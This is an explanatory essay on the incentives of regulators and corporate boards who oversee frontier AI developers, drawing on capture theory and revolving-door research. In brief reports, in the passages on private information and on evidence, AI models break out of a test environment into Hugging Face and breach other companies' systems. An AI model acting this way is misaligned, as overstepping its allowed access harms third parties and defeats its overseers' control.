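# Incentive Design for Regulators and Corporate Boards Overseeing Frontier AI

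## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and why their incentives matter

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX. Public officials and the companies' own board directors are responsible for restraining them. Trustees and outside auditors do some of the same work, and the word "overseer" covers all four groups.

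Incentive design is the study of how pay, job prospects, legal duties and access to information affect the decisions of regulators and corporate directors. Most empirical research on it comes from older fields such as banking, securities and pollution control. For AI, the question is whether these factors can change how firmly regulators and directors check a frontier developer.

Overseers' incentives matter even when no one is corrupt. An honest inspector may still let problems pass if they hope to work in the industry one day, have too many files to review, and depend on the company for every test result.

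### Two chains of delegation

Overseers act on behalf of someone else. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature sets up an agency, and the agency supervises the companies. Inside a company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint and supervise managers. Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever takes it on the agent.

| Principal | Agent | What the principal cannot easily see |
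|---|---|---|
| Voters | Legislators and, in the US, the president | Private dealings with companies |
| Legislature or president | Agency | How hard officials look, and what they let pass |
| Agency | Frontier developer | Test results, real capabilities, effort spent on safety |
| Shareholders, or a charitable mission | Directors | What the board asks, and what it ignores |
| Directors | Managers | Whatever managers leave out of the board papers |

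Everyone in the middle of a chain of delegation is both an agent and a principal. An official at the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, is an agent of EU lawmakers and a principal to OpenAI. Giving that official more power over OpenAI helps only if the official also has a reason to use it.

Two of the links fit the theory loosely. A developer never agreed to work for an agency and would often prefer not to be regulated. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, still applies the theory to regulation because the regulated party knows far more about what is going on than the regulator does. A mission is also an odd principal, since it cannot vote, sue or complain, so someone has to act on its behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated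 public purpose. Each also gives a separate body a role in choosing its directors.

A chain of oversight can also fail when every agent in it is loyal. Directors who serve their shareholders faithfully will hurry a model to market if the shareholders want revenue, and an agency that serves a president faithfully will go easy on the companies if the president wants speed. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that the United States is in this position, and that both officials and companies have financial and political reasons to accelerate. Austin cites President Trump's threat to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against companies that tried to slow down, and a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if development slowed as a result. Respondents give up nothing by answering a poll, so it is weak evidence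 of how people would vote. But if Austin is right, the failure is at the top of the chain, between voters and the people they elect, and changing how inspectors are paid would not fix it.

In the United States, public oversight of frontier AI developers now relies on private oversight. In September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI) with frontier developers, which promised to police themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) gives the number of developers as six. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials including Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the White House task force on AI, believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. They have a point, since a director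 who has a written warning finds it harder to plead ignorance. But securities law protects investors, so it does little for a person who is harmed by a model and owns no shares.

### Hidden information and hidden effort

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when theirs differ and you cannot see everything they do. Both conditions are necessary, because you could trust someone whose interests matched yours, and if you could see everything they did, an order backed by a penalty would usually be enough.

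Private information means facts that one party knows and the other cannot easily check. Unpublished test results are the clearest example in AI. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so the AI Office could do little to compel an earlier account.

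A company keeps private both its test results and the decisions behind them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a developer decides what "safe" means, which evidence settles a test and when to stop testing, and that no rule obliges it to disclose these as decisions. A complete table of scores still leaves out the tests the company chose not to run.

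Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe effort or care. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover has less reason to drive carefully and the insurer cannot see how they drive. In AI, the hidden effort is safety work. One developer may have its staff spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave, while another runs a standard set of questions and stops at the first clean result. Both can send the regulator a short report with the same conclusion. Careful testing costs money and delays a release, and much of the harm from careless testing would fall on outsiders, so the developer has a reason to do less of it than the regulator would want.

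Adverse selection arises when the principal cannot observe what type of agent it is dealing with. Insurers face it when people who know they are ill buy the most cover. An AI regulator faces it when it cannot observe what a model can do. Voluntary testing is vulnerable because a developer that expects a clean result gains by taking part, while one that suspects its model is good at breaking into computer systems has the most reason to stay away. So far the largest developers have taken part, and Curi reports that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is harder to say what those reviews involved. The White House settled its testing framework in August 2026 and had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

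The standard theory assumes that agents know their own type, but Howell observes that even insiders are still learning what their AI systems can do. Some of what a regulator wants to know is therefore not yet known to anyone. A reward for honesty can bring out only what a company already knows, and it may even discourage the company from investigating further if a bad result brings trouble.

Legislators who oversee regulators, and shareholders who oversee boards, face the same difficulties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Legislators can count such requests, but they cannot easily tell how closely officials read the replies. Similarly, shareholders can learn that a board has a safety committee without learning whether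 its members ever ask difficult questions.

### The present overseers

Federal oversight in the United States rests mainly on voluntary agreements. The testing body is a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its jobs as evaluating models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, serving as industry's main point of contact in government, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These jobs can conflict, because a harsh public finding about an American model would serve the evaluation work but might also give a foreign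 government a reason to regulate.

CAISSI is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research. It is also unclear who the center answers to. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that findings might now be softened to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the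 center attention and money. Both could happen, and a center that answers to both the Commerce Department and the White House will tend to serve whichever controls its future.

The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, sits above CAISSI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led it since October 2026, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has also told the companies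 to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed their own disclosure laws for frontier developers.

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of any of these bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has far more money than CAISSI, but it tests models by agreement with the developers and has no legal power to stop a release.

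Corporate boards are the private overseers of frontier AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each have their own board. Alphabet's board oversees Google, and SpaceX's board oversees its AI division, so these directors must also consider other businesses, such as search advertising or rockets.

### What sets AI apart from banking and medicines

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. An AI regulator therefore has few companies to compare, whereas a bank supervisor can spot an outlier among thousands of banks. If one developer leaves a voluntary scheme, the scheme loses a large part of the industry. But with so few companies, a regulator could know each one well, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the developers' offices. Ball and Ramakrishnan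 want the law to regulate the company as a whole instead of each model, as American law often does in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

Their main reason is how fast the technology changes. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough stand-in for dangerous ability. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its strength from working longer on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Kupor draws a different conclusion from the pace of change, and told Axios that rigid legislation would soon be obsolete. That pace is a reason to avoid fixed technical thresholds, but not a reason to avoid placing duties on the company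 and the people who run it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would.

Rare and extreme harms cause a deeper difficulty, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that being careful costs an overseer an amount *c*, in extra work, quarrels with the company or lost job offers, and that care lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that the overseer loses an amount *L* if the disaster happens. Care pays only if

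*c* + 0.01*L* < 0.02*L*, that is, if *L* > 100*c*.

If both probabilities are ten times smaller, *L* must exceed 1,000*c*. The figures are invented, but in general, when care removes only a little risk, the penalty for failure has to be enormous, and there is a limit to what an official or a director can lose. A clean record is also weak evidence of care. At the original probabilities, a careful overseer would see no disaster over a five-year term about 95% of the time, and a careless one about 90%. Incentives that depend on a disaster happening are therefore weak, and workable ones have to be tied to something observable sooner, such as whether a test took place or a report arrived on time.

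Drug regulators can learn from trials what a drug does to patients before it goes on sale, and bank supervisors have generations of failures to study. AI overseers have very little of either kind of evidence. Howell borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot, and complains that the EU's AI Act uses the word "risk" 767 times and mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense. Evidence has begun to accumulate since then. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Incidents of this size are the closest thing overseers have to data, and much of what they know about these incidents comes from the companies.

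Most of the people who could interpret such data also work for the companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of the government's "dearth of technical expertise". Howell cites a US agency that found too few people with the right skills, because developers and regulators were competing for the same ones. The competition is unequal, since CAISSI's whole annual budget is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that a frontier system costs to produce. An overseer in that position has to rely on the industry for staff and explanations, which can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

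## How an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees

The economic theory of regulatory capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply (Stigler 1971). Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, list the four ways Stigler thought businesses wanted the state to use its coercive power: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. In return, businesses offer politicians campaign money, help getting out the vote, and jobs for party members.

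An industry can often lobby more effectively than the public because a few companies share the gains from a weak rule while millions of people share the costs. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in total, and exposes 300 million people to expected harm worth $2 billion. Each developer gains enough to justify hiring many lobbyists. Each member of the public loses less than $7, and few people would spend an afternoon reading a proposed rule to save that amount. The weak rule can therefore be adopted even though the expected harm is twice the savings. AI makes the imbalance worse because the harm may be years away and nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

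Stigler's evidence was weak. He found that American states set stricter limits on trucks where railroads ran shorter routes and so competed with them, and he took this as a sign that the railroads had obtained protection. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long rail routes may have been less densely populated, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A government that served the public might have set the same limits. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States also began to deregulate airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if industries obtain regulation to keep competitors out.

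Sam Peltzman corrected part of the theory in 1976. Officials need support from voters as well as industry, so in his version they favour an industry only until the next concession would lose them more support than it gained. An industry therefore rarely gets everything it wants, and it should get less when voters are paying attention.

By the time Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the field in 2006, scholars broadly agreed that capture requires industry influence on policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) draw on Dal Bó's account and two later ones to define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. They also cite his review on private threats and on the control of what officials know, so by 2006 the idea had grown well beyond Stigler's market for favours.

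### A deal to keep quiet

Stigler made little distinction between legislators and the officials who work under them. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985, published 1986) studied organisations as chains of principals and agents and argued that coalitions within them can considerably reduce supervision and communication. Laffont and Tirole (1988, journal version 1991) then applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*.

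In the model, Congress pays a monopoly to produce something but cannot see whether the firm's costs are low or high. An agency has the time and skill to investigate, but it doesn't always learn the answer. It can hide a finding but cannot forge one. If the agency reports that costs are low, Congress pays the firm accordingly. If it reports nothing, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. A low-cost firm therefore gains when the agency hides what it found.

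A safety test has the same structure. A government evaluator finds that a developer's new model does badly, and a senior official relies on the evaluator's report to decide what happens to the launch. Let Δ be the developer's gain if the evaluator stays silent. The developer can offer a favour in return. Outright bribes are uncommon, and Laffont and Tirole list the usual substitutes: a later job, a friendship, an end to public criticism of the agency, or campaign money for a politician with power over it. Each of these is worth less to the evaluator than it costs the developer. Let *k* be the evaluator's benefit as a share of the developer's cost.

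The developer would spend at most Δ on silence, so the evaluator can gain at most *k*Δ from it. If reporting the result earns the evaluator a reward *s* on top of normal pay, no deal is worthwhile as long as

*s* ≥ *k*Δ.

In Laffont and Tirole's notation, each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so *k* = 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose that a bad result would cost the developer $500 million in delay and lost sales, and that only 2% of a favour's cost reaches the evaluator (*k* = 0.02). The reward must then be at least 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million, which is far above a civil servant's pay and equal to the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Both inputs are invented, and *k* would be very hard to measure. But a more realistic bonus of $100,000 would be enough only if the developer stood to lose at most $5 million, or if at most 0.02% of a favour's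 cost reached the evaluator.

The model allows for honest officials. Laffont and Tirole count the risk of prosecution and officials' concern for public service among the things that make a favour worth less to its recipient. For someone who would refuse any favour, *k* is zero and no reward is necessary. The formula gives the cost of using money to keep officials honest when conscience and the fear of prosecution are not enough.

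A bigger problem for AI is the assumption that the agency cannot forge a finding. Safety results are often open to interpretation, and an evaluator who could earn $10 million by reporting danger would have a strong reason to interpret ambiguous results as signs of danger.

### Making silence worth less

No agency will pay such rewards, so the practical remedies change the other side of the inequality. Laffont and Tirole mainly propose cutting the stake. In their model, Congress gives the firm a weaker incentive to reduce its costs, which shrinks the rent the firm would keep if the overseer stayed silent. For AI, a worrying test result could lead to a short delay and extra safeguards instead of a cancelled launch. If that cut the stake from $500 million to $50 million, the necessary reward would fall to $1 million. But milder consequences also give the developer less reason to build a safe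 model. A heavy fine for hiding results avoids this problem, provided there is a fair chance that they will be discovered.

Congress can also cut the agency's discretion, which Laffont and Tirole measure by how strongly decisions respond to the agency's reports. If every model above a certain size needs the same safeguards whatever the evaluator finds, companies have little reason to pay for the evaluator's silence. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in a companion paper also called *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, argue more generally that limits on a regulator's powers change its incentive to side with interest groups. But such a rule also wastes the evaluator's knowledge, and fixed technical thresholds soon go out of date in AI.

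Another approach is to make favours harder to pass on. Limits on gifts, public records of meetings and restrictions on later jobs all lower *k*, and halving *k* would halve the necessary reward. Laffont and Tirole prove that in their model society gains as favours become more costly to deliver. They also note that job restrictions do harm where an industry's managers are in short supply, as AI specialists are.

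Finally, a government can share the work among several evaluators. Suppose five evaluators all see the bad result and any one of them can report it. The developer has to buy the silence of all five with the same $500 million, so each needs a reward of only *k*Δ/5, or $2 million. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal for private regulators that would sell their services to AI companies under government oversight, counts several sources of data and expertise as an advantage. But it warns that the regulators might collude with each other or help their clients cheat the government. *Both eyes open* (2023) also favours many regulators with overlapping duties. It does not model capture, but it warns that if the prize for being first to market is large enough, companies' rewards may outweigh anything a government could offer.

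Laffont and Tirole found that letting the company's opponents lobby the agency too can make things worse. In an extension of their model, people who live near the firm suffer from its pollution. A better-informed Congress would order more output from a high-cost firm, and hence more pollution, so the neighbours also want the agency to hide what it knows. The firm and its neighbours have different aims, but both gain from keeping Congress ignorant, so their influence adds up, whereas Peltzman would expect it to balance out. Customers who would gain from the truth have no such influence, because an agency with the right reward reports the truth anyway. The finding depends on Congress being unable to do without the firm's product. A government can refuse or delay a single AI model, so opposing lobbies may work better for AI than in Laffont and Tirole's model.

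In the model, Congress always chooses rules under which no deal takes place, but the distortions in those rules leave society worse off. The need to keep a regulator honest may therefore harm the public even when there are no scandals. Laffont and Tirole also assume, as a simplification, that Congress serves the public. If the people at the top want a lenient agency, they will not want any of these remedies.

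### Capture without a favour

In material capture, the overseer gets something in return for serving the company. But an overseer can also sincerely come to share the company's view. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites the danger of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator, grants that capture need not be corrupt.

In informational capture, a company influences an overseer by shaping what the overseer knows. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that well-funded parties gain an advantage in rulemaking by submitting large volumes of technical material (recounted in Tran, Gueorguieva et al., *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. A small staff cannot check thousands of technical pages, and opponents with less money cannot answer them,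 so the agency may accept the industry's account by default. A company can also withhold facts from an overseer.

James Kwak described cultural capture among financial regulators, in which overseers are swayed by people they identify with, mix with and look up to. A bank supervisor who went to the same universities as the bankers, meets them socially and thinks they are exceptionally clever will find their arguments more convincing than a consumer group's. Status could have an even stronger influence in AI, because the developers employ so many of the leading experts.

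Rewards for reporting do little against informational or cultural capture. An evaluator who sincerely believes that a test result is harmless is not hiding anything, and a ban on gifts will not change the evaluator's mind. Informational capture calls for independent expertise and other sources of evidence. For cultural capture, Wei and colleagues mention recruiting officials from varied backgrounds and making them aware of the danger, but many of the experts they interviewed thought targeted measures could do little about it.

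### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to find out which of these channels AI companies use. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

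| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Management of information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Agenda-setting means influencing what the debate is about. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and they published voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else and their critics lose the argument.

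These counts record the opinions of a small, hand-picked group who had just read a prepared list, so they do not measure how much any channel changed a decision. They also date from before any general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, the UK or the EU, so the experts were mostly describing pressure on lawmakers. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with AI companies the way Kwak describes in finance, but there were hardly any AI supervisors at the time who could have done so.

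In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) have since looked for signs of influence in news articles about major AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can show that companies use a method, but they are poor evidence of whether it works.

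In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues tested the information channel using 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, issued by 10 agencies. They removed mass mailings, appended reports and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had marked by hand. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

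Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other group except private individuals, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were swamping regulators with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses cited mostly websites, while the trade associations that represent them cited far more laws and government documents, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to their associations.

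Many organisations cited their own work, and businesses did not stand out. More than half of the self-citations came from 38 commenters, about 5% of those in this part of the analysis. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of informational capture through comments comes from a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence, not from industry as a whole.

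That conclusion holds for citations, but Wagner was concerned about volume. The comparison adjusts for length and leaves out appended reports, so it cannot show whether companies overwhelm regulators with the amount they submit. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the evidence changed any regulator's mind. Comments may matter less than their number suggests. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

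The most important information may never appear in a public comment. Information management came up in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, usually meaning that companies withheld important facts about their systems, while information overload came up in only one. A frontier developer can probably influence a regulator more by keeping a bad test result private than by sending it a long report.

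### When influence counts as capture

Regulators of a new technology need the industry's help, and some of that help is good. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave Congress useful facts mixed with points that suited the company. A regulator that refused to listen to such people would avoid the company's points but also lose the facts, which an agency short of experts can hardly do without.

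Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people blame capture for almost every regulatory failure and rarely prove it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission created to regulate the railroads to adopt the railroads' point of view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

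Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should say what policy would serve the public, show that actual policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and plausibly caused part of it. Capture of the Commerce Department's testing center would be hard to prove by this test. The center has stopped publishing its research, which suits any developer with a bad result. But a critic would first have to say what the center ought to publish, since some findings about weapons or cyberattacks could help attackers. The critic would then have to show that developers wanted publication to stop and worked to stop it. A president who wanted faster development for his own reasons could have ended publication without any lobbying.

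Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may lead them to miss real cases of capture. The requirement fits cultural capture badly, because a regulator can come to admire an industry without anyone having planned it. The resulting leniency may be sincere, but it protects the public no better than leniency the industry set out to produce.

Carpenter and Moss separate strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but does not eliminate them. The contributors to their book studied a range of mostly American agencies and found that none was close to completely captured. Evidence that AI companies influence a regulator is therefore a reason to look for remedies, but it does not show that the regulator should be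 abolished.

Companies sometimes ask for regulation, and their motives are hard to read. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) notes that established firms may support rules that hurt their competitors. A safety regime that costs every developer $20 million a year takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 20% if it earns $100 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) predicts that the largest technology companies will shape AI-specific laws in their own favour, and favours relying on general law instead, such as liability for harm.

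The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were less worried about this. Most feared that rules would be too weak or absent, and only three mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the expense already keeps newcomers out. This argument is persuasive for frontier models, but less so for smaller companies that build on them. One policy analyst believed that some companies sincerely put public safety first. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force their competitors to match them.

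A rule can serve both the public and a large company, so a company's selfish motive for supporting it does not make it a bad rule. Public statements are weak evidence of motive, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's support means more when the rule would require the company to do something costly that it does not already do.

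## Regulators' later jobs and personal investments

A later job is the hardest to police of the favours on Laffont and Tirole's list, because it can influence an official without anyone offering it. An official who tests AI models knows which companies hire such people and roughly what they pay, and can start pleasing a future employer years before they discuss a job. Economists have studied the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, among bank supervisors, securities lawyers and patent examiners. Some found that the prospect of a later job made officials more lenient, and others found that it made them stricter.

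### Toughness and the later wage

If future employers reward leniency, officials will be lenient toward them. Economists call this the quid pro quo view, although the two sides may never discuss an exchange. If employers reward skill, an ambitious official has an incentive to be tough, since one way to impress a law firm that defends banks is to beat it in court. This is the human-capital or "schooling" view. A variant predicts complicated rules as well as tough ones, because someone who helped write a 900-page rule can later charge companies to explain it.

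Bengt Holmström's theory of career concerns, which he first set out in 1982, can cover all of these cases. In his model, employers cannot see a worker's talent and have to infer it from results. Workers therefore make an effort even without a bonus, because their results affect their future wages. The effect is strongest early in a career, when employers know least about the worker.

For a regulator, let *t* be the percentage of worrying findings that an evaluator follows up, and *t*₀ the percentage the evaluator would choose on the merits alone. The evaluator expects to move to industry with probability *p*, into a job worth *w*(*t*), and dislikes acting against their own judgement. If that dislike is worth ½*b*(*t* − *t*₀)² in dollars, the evaluator's best choice is

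*t* = *t*₀ + *p* × *w*′ / *b*,

where *w*′ is the slope of the wage, or how much one more point of toughness changes the value of the later job.

Suppose an evaluator would follow up 60% of findings on the merits, has an even chance of leaving for industry, and minds a 10-point departure from their own judgement as much as losing $10,000 (*b* = 200). If each extra point of toughness lowers the value of the later job by $4,000, the evaluator follows up only 50%. If each extra point raises it by $4,000, the evaluator follows up 70%. The effect of restricting later jobs also depends on the sign of this slope. Halving the chance of a move would raise the lenient evaluator's rate from 50% to 55% but lower the tough one's from 70% to 65%. A government that restricts later jobs without knowing the slope may therefore make its toughest evaluators more lenient.

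### Evidence that ambition makes officials tougher

In a 2015 study, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American stock markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Those who later went into private practice had generally enforced the law more aggressively, and Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, count the study as support for the view that officials try to signal competence. But deHaan and his colleagues also found signs of favour-seeking among lawyers based in Washington, and in cases where the opposing law firm employed many former SEC lawyers.

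Bank supervisors are harder to study because much of their work is confidential. *The Revolving Door in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2013) used about 35,000 CVs of current and former supervisors from a professional networking site to compare moves in and out of regulation with the number of enforcement actions in each state. Departures to the private sector did not fall when enforcement was intense, which counts against the quid pro quo view that banks reward leniency with jobs. Net movement from regulators to banks did fall at those times, but this was because agencies hired more people.

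Lucca and colleagues conclude that the revolving door is not a "blatantly pervasive" source of distortion, but leave open whether it matters in a few critical posts. Their data cover only people who post their CVs online. A bigger problem is that a supervisor may leave for a good job in a tough year without having been tough personally. Tough enforcement makes banks need advice from people who know the regulator, which raises the value of everyone who works there. The same demand appears elsewhere. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that companies appointed between 10% and 29% more former officials after a typical increase in an agency's restrictions on those companies.

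*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), by Shive and Forster, examines what happened to financial firms that hired former staff of six US regulators between 2001 and 2015. Their share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day the hire was announced. In the following quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firms borrowed less. Neither change followed when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it. This suggests that firms wanted help with managing risk, perhaps because their regulator had told them to get it. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. However, they could see only public enforcement, and a bank supervisor could easily favour a firm by giving it a private warning instead.

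Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Their draft gives the sample as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% moved there afterwards. Agencies run by people with private-sector careers took 53% more enforcement actions a year and collected penalties worth 486% more. They were also 45% to 60% more likely to produce rules that were more complex than average, judged by length and the number of obligations and conditions. Officials with stricter records later worked at better-run companies, as measured by sales per employee.

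These are large effects, but they are correlations. Presidents may choose people from business for agencies that are about to become more active. A few enormous cases may also account for much of the difference in penalties, since the two enforcement figures together imply that the average penalty was almost four times as large. The finding on complexity is a reason for caution about the result on toughness, because an agency head who writes more rules, and more complicated ones, may be protecting the public or making their own expertise more valuable. Both would appear as activity in Duchin and Wang's data.

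### Evidence that it makes them lenient

The clearest case of leniency toward future employers comes from the US patent office, which assigns applications to examiners roughly at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million applications with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The usual grant rate was about two in three, and examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant applications from firms that later hired them. Later inventors cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

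An examiner might favor a firm because they like it, and later work there for the same reason. To separate this preference from ambition, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms near the future employer that never hired the examiner. Examiners don't know which firms will have openings, but they often know where they want to live, so an ambitious examiner should be generous to every firm in that city. Examiners were indeed more generous to these nearby firms, and the patents they granted them were also of lower quality.

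This result is worrying for AI because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters or large offices around San Francisco Bay. An evaluator who hopes to work for one of them has a reason to please all of them. AI specialists can also raise their pay far more by leaving than patent examiners can, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think their figures understate the problem elsewhere because examiners gain relatively little.

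Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao came closest to testing a remedy. For one year after senior federal employees leave, US law bars them from contacting their former agency on its business and from representing or advising foreign entities. The bar applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so employees can avoid it by staying just below that level. Using records of 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found unusually many people just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including the SEC. They estimate that 49% of staff at those agencies limit their pay in this way, giving up an average of $6,400. Such employees earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues early on, then accepted fewer as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government, and more likely to go into lobbying when they did.

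The SEC's exemption from the restriction ended in 2013, which created a natural experiment. SEC employees began to cluster below the threshold only from 2014. After the change, SEC lawyers above the threshold, who had just lost some of their outside options, stepped up enforcement. In the formula, cutting *p* raised *t*, so the slope of the wage must have been negative. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies where employees clustered below the threshold issued fewer rules and demanded less paperwork from companies. That comparison is weaker because those agencies differ from others in many ways, including how independent they are.

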